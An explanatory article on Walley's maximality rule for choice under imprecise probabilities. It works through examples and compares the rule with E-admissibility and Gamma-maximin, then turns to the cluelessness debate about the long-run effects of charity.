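# The maximality rule for choice under imprecise credences

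## What the rule says and how to apply it

The maximality rule is a decision rule for agents whose beliefs are too unsettled to give each possible outcome a single probability. A set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs, and the rule permits an option unless one other available option is better under every function in the set. The statistician Peter Walley named the rule in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), but the idea is older. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, lists earlier work on it under different names by the philosopher Isaac Levi, the economist Amartya Sen and others. More recently, the rule has become part of a debate in ethics over whether anyone can tell which actions do more good in the long run.

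### Beliefs without a single probability

Anyone who knows the make-up of a shuffled pack of 52 cards can calculate that the top card has a 6/52 probability of being a red picture card. For many other questions, there is nothing to calculate from. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of snow in London on a New Year's Day some years ahead. A person may think this unlikely, far from impossible, and certainly more likely than snow at midsummer, but still have no grounds for putting its probability at 0.35 instead of 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example about climate, asking why someone's degree of belief in more than four degrees of warming by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001.

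Orthodox Bayesian theory represents a rational agent's beliefs by a single probability function, which assigns every event a number between 0 and 1. The alternative is to use a set of such functions, called a credal set (or, by some authors, a representor). Whatever all the functions agree on counts as the agent's view. If every function gives snow at New Year a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and a higher probability than snow at midsummer, then the agent thinks snow is more likely at New Year. Where the functions disagree, the agent has no settled view. The set is often compared to a committee whose members each have precise opinions.

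Some advocates of credal sets hold that rationality permits but does not require them. Others, including James Joyce, hold that an agent's beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence warrants, so a precise probability for New Year snow would be a mistake. An agent with a credal set need not be confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's description of an agent who judges quite clearly that, on the available evidence, a determinate number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Thinking harder may not help such an agent because, as Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, reflection cannot make up for missing information.

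Another argument comes from people's choices. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 at least allows both. The strength of this argument is open to dispute, because some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than most discussions assume.

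Maximising expected value no longer yields one answer when an agent has a credal set. An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by a probability function, and different functions in the set can give the same option different expected values. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) illustrates the problem with a coin. The agent knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and must take one of six bets. The payoffs are in units of value to the agent, and the choice of bet does not affect the coin.

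| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value if P(heads) = 0.28 | Expected value if P(heads) = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

If the probability of heads is below 2/5, bet 2 has the highest expected value. Between 2/5 and 2/3 bet 3 does, and above 2/3 bet 1 does. If the agent picked a number inside the interval and maximised expected value with it, the choice of bet would depend on an arbitrary number.

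### The definition

Let P be the credal set, and write E_p(f) for the expected value of option f under the probability function p. The preference relation behind the rule is:

f ≻ g if and only if E_p(f) > E_p(g) for every p in P.

An option f is then permissible on a menu (the set of available options) if and only if the menu contains no option g with g ≻ f.

The rule excludes f only if a single option has a higher expected value than f under every function in P. So f can be permissible even if every function ranks some option above it, whereas Levi's E-admissibility would exclude f in that case. If P has only one member, the rule reduces to maximising expected value. If P has several, the relation ≻ is a strict partial order: it is transitive and never runs both ways between two options, but it may leave some pairs unranked. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a bet on red wins with probability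 1/3 and a bet on blue with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so neither is preferred. The same goes for bets on "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow". The rule therefore permits the choices that many people make in Ellsberg's problem, but it also permits the opposite ones.

Walley added a proviso that also rules out an option if some rival weakly dominates it, meaning that the rival pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in at least one. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* shows why this is needed with an example. A coin's probability of heads is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1. Bet a pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Bet b pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. For a fair coin, a is worth 50 pence and b about a tenth of a penny. But both bets are worth nothing if the coin can never land heads, and both are worth £1 if it always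 does. Bet a is therefore not better under every function, so without the proviso the rule would permit b, although a pays out whenever b does. The proviso makes a difference only when some function in the credal set gives zero probability to all the states in which the two options differ, which is why Schervish and colleagues treat it as a minor refinement.

However, adding a penny to b, paid whatever happens, is enough to avoid the proviso. If the coin can never land heads, the improved bet is worth a penny and a is worth nothing, so the improved bet is permissible. Bradley finds this unfortunate and takes it as a reason to read the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice, so that a permissible option may still be a bad choice.

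### Working through the six bets

No bet in Troffaes's menu weakly dominates another, so the proviso makes no difference there. Comparing the bets in pairs eliminates two of them.

Bet 5 eliminates bet 4 because it is ahead across the whole range of probabilities, by 0.05 at 0.28 and by as much as 1.10 at 0.70. No other bet could eliminate bet 4. Bet 3 comes closest, but it trails bet 4 by 0.02 at 0.28.

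Bet 1 eliminates bet 6. Its lead is about 0.19 at the lower end of the credal set and 0.02 at the upper end, and would reach zero only at a probability of 0.75, which is outside the set.

The other four bets, 1, 2, 3 and 5, are permissible. Bet 2 has the highest expected value at a credence of 0.28, bet 3 at 0.5 and bet 1 at 0.70, so no rival beats any of them at every credence. Bet 5 never has the highest expected value, but no single rival beats it at every credence either, because it beats bets 1 and 3 at 0.28 and bet 2 at 0.70.

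How much the rule excludes depends on how much the agent knows. If the agent had known that the probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.60, bet 3 would have beaten the other five and been the only permissible bet. All six would have been permissible if the agent had known nothing, because the credal set would then have run from 0 to 1. Under complete ignorance, one option beats another only if it pays more in every state or, by Walley's proviso, if it weakly dominates the other.

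Bets 1 and 6 also show why comparing ranges of expected value is the wrong way to apply the rule. Across the credal set, the expected value of bet 1 ranges from 1.12 to 2.80, and that of bet 6 from 0.93 to 2.78. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so someone who compared only the ranges would conclude that the bets cannot be ranked. But bet 6 reaches 2.78 only if the probability of heads is 0.70, when bet 1 is worth 2.80. A comparison of ranges leaves out the fact that the two expected values rise and fall together. Interval dominance eliminates an option only when its whole range lies below a rival's, and therefore keeps bet 6. Gamma-maximin also uses each option's range separately, since it ranks options by the lower end.

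The correct test is to take the difference between the two bets first, and then check whether its expected value is positive for every probability function in the set. In symbols, f ≻ g when the minimum of E_p(f − g) over the credal set is above zero. Walley interprets this minimum as a price. An agent who prefers bet 1 to bet 6 would pay something to swap bet 6 for bet 1, and here any price below 0.02 would be worth paying whatever the coin's true bias within the interval.

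### Why the corners are enough

The comparisons that eliminated bets 4 and 6 used only the two ends of the interval, 0.28 and 0.70. This is enough because E_p(f − g) is the sum of the payoff differences in each state, weighted by the probabilities, and so it is linear in the probability of heads. If it is above zero at both ends of the interval, it is above zero at every probability between them.

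The same reasoning works with more than two states if the credal set is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). The extreme points, or corners, of such a set are the members that are not weighted averages of other members. Every other member is a weighted average of corners, so the expected difference under that member is the same weighted average of the differences at the corners and cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

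Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses the example of a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Someone judges that a win has probability at most 1/2, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The probability functions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. At its first corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At the second, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each. At the third, all three results are equally probable. Suppose one bet pays 1 on a win, plus 0.1 whatever the result, and another pays 1 on a draw. The first bet's expected value exceeds the second's by 0.1, 0.35 and 0.1 at the three corners. All three differences are positive, so the first bet is preferred.

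The agent in this example must keep the whole triangle, not just the highest and lowest probability of each outcome. Those limits (1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, 0 to 1/3 for a loss) don't preserve the judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw. For example, they allow a function that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6. Under that function the bet on the draw has the higher expected utility, so the preference disappears.

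The assumption that the set is convex is harmless, because adding averages to a set never changes a comparison between two options. An agent who knows only that the coin's bias is either 0.28 or 0.70 gets the same four permissible bets. The assumption that the set is closed matters more, because without it the definition in terms of every function and the test in terms of a positive minimum can give different answers. Schervish and colleagues compare a sure 0.4 with a bet that is worth 1 if a certain event occurs and nothing otherwise, when the probability of the event is strictly above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The bet is better under every function in the set, but its lead shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0.4, and an agent who checked that boundary value would find a tie.

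For larger problems, the minimum can be found by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. With k options there are up to k(k − 1) differences to check, or 30 for Troffaes's six bets. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, halve this number by first sorting the options by expected value under any one function in the set, since an option can lose only to something above it in that order. They also use transitivity, which ensures that every eliminated option in a finite menu loses to some permissible one. The agent can therefore discard an option as soon as another beats it and leave it out of later comparisons.

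### Maximal without being optimal

The idea of choosing an option that no other option beats comes from the general theory of choice, particularly Sen's work on social choice, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into a collective one. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal if the ranking doesn't compare every pair of options. In the coin example, four bets are maximal, but none is at least as good as the other three under every function, so an agent who required an optimal bet could not choose any.

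Sen's main illustration, which doesn't involve probability, is about a man called Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After as much reasoning as the question allows, Ashraf may be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this gap assertive incompleteness, meaning that it is a conclusion of Ashraf's reasoning and not a sign that the reasoning is unfinished. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs of outcomes, and can sensibly choose to save either the city or the thousand people over anything worse.

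Sen contrasts this with tentative incompleteness, which more information or more thought might remove. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. The haystacks are usually said to be equally good, but Sen prefers a version in which one is probably larger or better and the ass cannot work out which. Either haystack is clearly better than starving, and the ass cannot identify either as better than the other, so both are maximal and it may eat from either. Sen says of such cases generally that advice to find out more evades the question of what to do now.

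Walley's rule has the same structure. It takes an incomplete ranking, rules out any option that is worse than another, and permits the rest. The gaps in the ranking come from conflicting values in the Nineveh case, where the outcomes are clear, and from the unsettled probability of heads in the coin case, where the values are fixed numbers. In this respect, the ass is closer to Walley's agent than Ashraf is. The difference between Sen and Walley is one of emphasis, since Sen explicitly includes gaps in information, including some that nobody can close in practice, and accepts weighting by probabilities only where reliable probabilities exist.

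Evidence often closes gaps of Walley's kind sooner or later, but Mahtani describes an exception known as belief inertia. An agent's credal set for heads on the 25th toss of a strange coin covers every value between 0 and 1. The coin then lands heads 24 times in a row. The agent updates each function in the set by the normal rule, but some functions initially gave heads such low probabilities that they still give the next toss only a tiny chance of heads, so the range remains 0 to 1. An agent with a credal set this wide could gather evidence for a long time without the rule excluding any more options.

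### What happens when the menu changes

Sen also formulated conditions on how choices from different menus should fit together, and three of them help show what "permissible" means under this rule.

Condition alpha requires that an option permissible on a menu stay permissible when other options are removed. Bradley's example of a violation is a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. The maximality rule satisfies alpha, because if nothing on the long menu beats an option, nothing on a shorter menu taken from it can. However, removing options may make an impermissible option permissible. If bet 1 is withdrawn from Troffaes's menu, bet 6 becomes permissible, since only bet 1 beat it. Bets 2, 3 and 5 remain permissible.

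Under condition gamma, an option that is permissible on each of two menus must also be permissible on the menu that combines them. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are on offer. The rule satisfies gamma for much the same reason it satisfies alpha. It compares an option with one rival at a time, and any rival on the combined menu was already on one of the smaller menus.

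The maximality rule violates condition beta, which requires that if two options are both permissible on a menu, then when the menu grows, either both remain permissible or neither does. Bradley gives a counterexample with three bets on a coin whose probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1. Bet g pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet h pays £10 on tails and nothing on heads. When these are the only two options, both are permissible, since g is better if heads is likely and h is better if tails is. Now add bet k, which pays £11 on heads and £1 on tails. Bet k pays £1 more than g however the coin lands, so g is no longer permissible. But if the coin is sure to land tails, h is worth £10 and k only £1, so h remains permissible.

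If g and h had been equally good, k would have eliminated both, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. The fact that both are permissible must therefore mean only that the agent prefers neither to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same test to distinguish indecision from indifference. A small improvement to one of two equally good options breaks the tie, but adding a pound to g leaves the agent still undecided between g and h.

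Bradley does not count the failure of beta against the rule. Beta makes sense when an agent measures all options on a single scale, but the functions in a credal set that disagree each give a different scale. Bradley borrows a comparison from the economist Robert Sugden, in which one racing car is faster and another handles better. The faster car wins when the two race alone and the other wins in traffic, so which of them comes first depends on what else is on the track. Similarly, g and h are good under different hypotheses about the coin. Option k is better than g under all of them, but it is no substitute for h when tails is likely.

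## How it differs from E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin

The best-known rules for choosing with a credal set permit different bets from Troffaes's coin-toss menu. Maximality permits bets 1, 2, 3 and 5. Levi's E-admissibility permits only bets 1, 2 and 3, and Gamma-maximin permits only bet 5, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands.

### Three verdicts on a sure 2.35

E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function in the credal set. Bet 5 never has the highest expected value. Bet 2 is worth more than 2.35 if the probability of heads is below 0.4125, and bet 3 is worth more than 2.35 if it is above 0.35, so at every probability at least one of them is worth more than bet 5. Bet 5 comes closest at 0.4, where bets 2 and 3 are both worth 2.40.

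Gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set (often written Γ, or gamma) is highest. The lowest value is 2.35 for bet 5, 2.28 for bet 3 and at most 1.25 for the others. An agent who follows this rule gives up bet 3, worth 2.70 if the probability of heads is 0.70, to gain 0.07 in worst-case expected value. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. Maximality fits this view because it lets a cautious agent take bet 5 and a bolder one decline it.

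The definitions of maximality and E-admissibility differ only in the order of their clauses:

- Maximality permits f if, for every rival g, there is some p in P such that E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g).
- E-admissibility permits f if there is some p in P such that, for every rival g, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g).

Maximality permits bet 5 because, for each rival, bet 5 does at least as well under some credence function, which may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single credence function under which bet 5 does at least as well as every rival. With only two options, each has one rival, so the two rules always agree.

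Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare the credal set to a panel of experts advising a politician. Under E-admissibility, the politician may take a course only if a single expert considers it best. Under maximality, the politician may take a course if, for each alternative, some expert considers the course at least as good, however much those experts disagree. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that limits how far apart the experts' probabilities may be. Bet 5 would pass if the limit allowed their probabilities of heads to differ by 0.0625, the gap between 0.35 and 0.4125.

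Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if some function ranks an option top, no rival is better under every function. Gamma-maximin options are also maximal if the credal set is closed and the agent has first removed any weakly dominated options. If g is better than f under every function, then f is worth less than g under the function that gives g its lowest value. So f has a lower minimum, and Gamma-maximin rejects it. Troffaes proves both results. But a Gamma-maximin option need not be E-admissible, as bet 5 shows.

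### The argument from mixtures

The main argument for E-admissibility uses a mixture, an option that picks among other options by a random device with known chances. Suppose a mixture gives the agent bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.40 if it lands tails. The mixture is worth 2.40 whatever the probability of heads, so it beats bet 5 under every function. Troffaes suggests that perhaps bet 5 should not count as optimal.

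No mixture of the available options can have a higher expected value than an E-admissible option under every credence function in the set. The E-admissible option has the highest expected value of any available option under at least one of those functions. A mixture's expected value is a weighted average of its components' expected values, so it cannot be higher than that option's under the same function.

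Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the menu contains all mixtures of its options and the credal set is closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues give their own proof, which shows that if no function in such a set ranks an option top, as with bet 5, then some mixture of the E-admissible options beats it under every function. Adding mixtures to the menu therefore makes maximality exclude exactly the options that E-admissibility already excluded.

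Both conditions on the credal set matter. Suppose an agent knows that the probability of heads is exactly 0.28 or exactly 0.70, so the credal set is not convex. Maximality still permits four bets, but E-admissibility now permits only bet 2, which is best at 0.28, and bet 1, which is best at 0.70. Bet 3 is not best at either probability, but no mixture of bets 1 and 2 beats it at both, so the rules disagree about bet 3 even if the agent can randomise.

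Schervish and colleagues illustrate the role of closure with three options that tie under exactly one probability function, which assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to three states. One of the options is not best under any other function in their set. E-admissibility permits that option if the set includes the function that produces the tie, and forbids it otherwise. Maximality permits it either way, because no mixture of the other two options beats it under all the remaining functions. Schervish and colleagues present this as a limitation of comparing options in pairs, which cannot distinguish the set that includes the function from the set that omits it.

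These credal sets are unusual. For ordinary ones, the agent can usually randomise, but this settles the dispute only if the agent accepts the result. When the agent can take bet 2 on two faces of a ten-sided die and bet 3 on the other eight, both rules reject bet 5 as worse. But if the die selects bet 2, the agent holds a bet that may be worth as little as 1.20, and either rule would permit exchanging it for bet 5.

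If the agent cannot randomise, or would not stick to the result, the mixture is not on the menu. Bradley sees no reason why an option's failure on a larger menu should count against it on the menu the agent faces. Defenders of E-admissibility can object to bet 5 without appealing to mixtures, because every function in the set ranks something above it. Mogensen, who calls E-admissibility the liberal rule, lists this first among the faults of maximality. But the better bet varies across the functions. At probabilities below 0.35 it is bet 2, and above 0.4125 it is bet 3 or bet 1, so the agent cannot name any single bet as preferable. Randomising settles the matter when it is available and binding. Otherwise the mixture argument does not help, and the question is whether agreement that an option is not the best is enough to reject it.

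### Bradley's case for maximality

Bradley's main objection to E-admissibility is that it violates condition gamma, the requirement about combining menus. The example uses a coin whose probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1. Bet l wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, bet m wins £10 on tails and loses £5 on heads, and n is the option of not betting.

E-admissibility permits n when the only alternative is l, since l has a negative expected value if the probability of heads is below 1/3. It also permits n when the only alternative is m, which has a negative expected value if that probability is above 2/3. But when all three are available, E-admissibility forbids n, because at every probability at least one of l and m has an expected value of £2.50 or more. Maximality permits n on all three menus.

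The objection is weaker than it appears, because it rests on the same fact as the mixture argument. An equal mixture of l and m is worth £2.50 under every function, just as the mixture of bets 2 and 3 is worth 2.40. Someone who thinks that bets 2 and 3 together count against bet 5 will also think that l and m together count against n, and will see no reason to accept gamma here. Bradley's example is most persuasive to people who already think that an option can be ruled out only by a single alternative.

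Levi's own theory adds a second step, which selects the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected value. In Troffaes's menu this is bet 3. Bradley shows that the combination violates condition alpha, which even plain E-admissibility satisfies. Suppose t pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and u pays £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, and u has the higher minimum expected value. Now add v, which loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Option u no longer has the highest expected value under any probability function, and t has a higher minimum than v, so adding v makes the agent switch from u to t even though the agent does not choose v. Weirich would not add the second step, and defends a rule close to E-admissibility that also covers agents with unsettled values. Weirich holds that nothing supports a stricter requirement, provided that an option's risk counts as part of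 its outcome.

Neither E-admissibility nor Gamma-maximin excludes what Bradley calls "almost dominated" bets, such as a bet on ten heads in a row with an extra penny, when the alternative is a bet on a single head. E-admissibility agrees with maximality on this pair. Gamma-maximin requires the ten-heads bet, because its lowest value is a penny and the lowest value of the single-head bet is nothing. Bradley also considers a rule that minimises regret, the largest amount by which an option may fall short of the best one available. This rule excludes the almost dominated bet, but it violates both alpha and gamma.

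In this example the verdict depends on a few extreme probability functions. If the credal set ran from 0.02 to 0.99 instead of from 0 to 1, the bet on a single head would be better under every function, and maximality would exclude the other bet. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this sensitivity as a general objection to maximality. There is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probability functions, so whether an outlier belongs to the set can be arbitrary, yet that outlier may determine which options are permissible. The objection applies equally to E-admissibility, which also permits the other bet because of those extreme functions.

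### Does Ellsberg's urn favour maximality?

Mogensen argues that Ellsberg's urn gives a reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility. No single probability function favours both popular choices (red over blue, and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow"), so Mogensen infers that E-admissibility rules out this pattern, whereas maximality permits it.

But people in Ellsberg's problem choose from two menus of two bets each, and maximality and E-admissibility agree on all two-option menus, as Mogensen notes later in the same paper. E-admissibility permits the bet on red because some functions give blue a probability of 1/3 or less, and the bet on "blue or yellow" because some give blue a probability of 1/3 or more. The rule doesn't require an agent to justify both choices with the same function.

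The argument might do better if the agent had to choose both bets at once, as a single plan. Let each prize be worth 1 and let b be the probability of blue. The four possible plans then have these expected values:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red, then "blue or yellow" (the popular choices) | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| Red, then "red or yellow" | 1/3 + (1 − b) = 4/3 − b |
| Blue, then "blue or yellow" | b + 2/3 |
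| Blue, then "red or yellow" | b + (1 − b) = 1 |

If b, the probability of blue, is 1/3, all four plans are worth 1. The popular plan then ties for best, which is enough for E-admissibility. The probability function with b = 1/3 belongs in the credal set, since 30 of the 60 unknown marbles may well be blue.

The tie would break if the popular plan cost a penny more than the others. No function would then rank it top, so E-admissibility would reject it. Maximality would reject it too, because the plan of betting on blue and then on "red or yellow" is worth exactly 1 under every function and would beat it by a penny. Ellsberg's urn therefore gives no support to maximality over E-admissibility. Of the three rules, only Gamma-maximin requires the popular choices. The lowest expected value of the bet on red is 1/3, against 0 for blue, and the lowest expected value of "blue or yellow" is 2/3, against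 1/3 for "red or yellow".

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that no satisfactory rule exists for agents with credal sets. In Elga's example, an agent is offered two bets on a proposition H in quick succession, and knows in advance that both offers are coming. Bet A pays 15 if H is false and loses 10 if H is true. Bet B pays 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. The probability of H in the agent's credal set ranges from, say, 0.1 to 0.8.

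| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Accept only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits the agent to refuse A, whose expected value may be as low as −5, and then to refuse B, whose expected value may be as low as −7.5. The agent then gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5. E-admissibility also permits both refusals, because the two rules agree when there are only two options. An agent with a single probability for H would never refuse both, because refusing A makes sense only if that probability is at least 0.6, and refusing B only if it is at most 0.4. Elga concludes that rational agents have precise credences.

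One reply is to apply the rule to whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every function, so maximality excludes the plan of refusing both and permits the other three. But suppose the agent plans to accept only B, and so refuses A. The agent then has to choose between nothing and a bet whose expected value is −7.5 under some function. If the rule applies to that choice alone, it permits refusing B too. The agent is guaranteed not to refuse both only if the original plan is binding. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the agent never faces a menu containing both "accept both" and "refuse both". The usual ban on choosing dominated options therefore does not cover Elga's case.

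Another reply is to deny that a sequence of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. On this view, each refusal is permissible but refusing both is irrational. Mogensen observes that anyone who accepts maximality and still wants to call the agent irrational must give this reply. A defender of maximality could also say that refusing both is not irrational. Elga finds this implausible but, in a passage Chandler quotes, admits to having "no additional arguments" against it.

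Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) draws on supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. An act is definitely permissible if every function permits it, definitely impermissible if every function forbids it, and otherwise indeterminate. Every function forbids at least one of Elga's two refusals, so an agent who refuses both has definitely done something wrong, but it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. Bet 5 is definitely impermissible on this view, and E-admissibility also forbids it.

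The same reasoning is a problem for the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, since every probability function rules out one of them unless it gives blue a probability of exactly 1/3. Karge (2021) reports Bradley's related objection that some replies to Elga undermine a central motivation for imprecise probabilities, and modifies the supervaluationist approach to answer it.

Chandler's own reply is that Gamma-maximin can handle the two bets if the agent reasons backwards from the second choice. After refusing A, the agent would refuse B too, because B has a lowest value of −7.5 and refusing it guarantees 0. After accepting A, the agent would accept B, because holding both bets guarantees 5, while A alone has a lowest value of −5. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Chandler proves that this works for any range of probabilities, provided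 the agent is sure that they will remember the first choice, keep the same credences about H and choose rationally the second time.

Foresight does not help maximality or E-admissibility in this way. Both rules permit either response to B whatever the agent did about A, so the agent cannot use them to predict the second choice. If agents think they are equally likely to accept B whether or not they accept A, the first choice depends only on the value of A. At a probability of 0.8 that value is −5, so refusing A is still permissible, and so is refusing B afterwards. Elga's example thus gives some reason to prefer Gamma-maximin to the other two rules, at least for those who think that refusing both bets is irrational.

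### Paying to avoid free evidence

Gamma-maximin does worse when an agent can gather evidence before choosing. In one of Bradley's examples, an agent chooses between options c and d, whose payoffs depend on a fair die and a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands on an odd number, c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. If the die lands on an even number, both options pay nothing on heads and £6 on tails.

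Before the die is thrown, c is worth £5 if the coin lands heads and £3 if it lands tails, while d is worth £1 if it lands heads and £7 if it lands tails. Gamma-maximin selects c, because its lowest value is £3 and d's is £1. But once the agent has seen the die land on an odd number, the lowest value is £0 for c and £2 for d, so the agent selects d. If the agent foresees this change, waiting to see the die amounts to choosing d, with a lowest value of £1, whereas choosing c at once has a lowest value of £3. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the agent to pay any price below £2 to avoid seeing the die, even though seeing it is free.

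Under maximality, both c and d are permissible after the agent sees an odd number. An agent who expects to choose d may pay to avoid seeing the die, because c is better if heads is likely, but may also look at it, because d is better if tails is likely. An agent who expects to choose c even after seeing the die has no reason to pay, since paying would lead to the same bet minus the fee. Mogensen cites a more general result by Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele, who found cases in which Gamma-maximin requires an agent to pay to avoid free information, while maximality only permits it.

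## The argument that we are clueless about which charity does more good

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, gives people almost no guidance. Most of an act's consequences lie too far in the future for anyone to predict, and together they probably matter more than the ones we can foresee. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for deep ignorance about whether an act's total consequences are better than those of an alternative. Maximality entered the debate later, when some philosophers concluded that this ignorance is too deep to represent with precise probabilities.

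### Effects that nobody can foresee

In one of Lenman's examples, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's crimes are among the consequences of sparing her. Much smaller acts can have effects on this scale. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who helps an old lady across the road and delays other people's journeys by a few seconds. The delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg somewhere, so everything the resulting child does is a consequence of helping the old lady.

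MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument in steps. The foreseeable consequences of most important acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever know whether an act is right. This applies even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who would be born later. But that decision was obviously wrong, so consequentialism is false.

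Greaves rejects the hope of some consequentialists that an act's distant effects fade, or that the good ones cancel out the bad. The effects don't fade, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. They don't cancel out either. If each effect is a random step of one unit up or down, the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 80 units after 10,000. Shiller defends a version of the fading view for a world with many genuinely random events. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before shuffling it does not change which card is likely to be on top afterwards. Similarly, random events in the generations after the bandit may have made the birth of someone like Hitler about equally likely whatever the bandit did.

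Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another, but denies that this matters if we choose by expected value. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help does. The two possibilities are equally probable, so they cancel out exactly and leave only the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

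The reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle because its general form contradicts itself. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives "red" a probability of 1/2 if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one if they are a long list of colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that reasoning about coin tosses and medical statistics depends on some restricted form of it. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

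### When there are reasons on both sides

The symmetry disappears when there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, other specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources people give. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, and charity evaluators have consistently ranked it among the most cost-effective charities. The standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. It leaves out what those children and their descendants will do, how falling child mortality affects how many children people have, and whether foreign funding weakens the pressure on governments to provide health care.

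Saving children's lives also affects population size. These effects may be larger than the benefit to the children themselves, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether they are good or bad. This makes the case complex. In a simple case, the possible effects are symmetric. For example, moving a hand to the left may cause a hurricane, but so may keeping it still, by the same mechanism. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not symmetric in this way, and no plausible principle assigns a claim a probability of exactly 1/2 whenever the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

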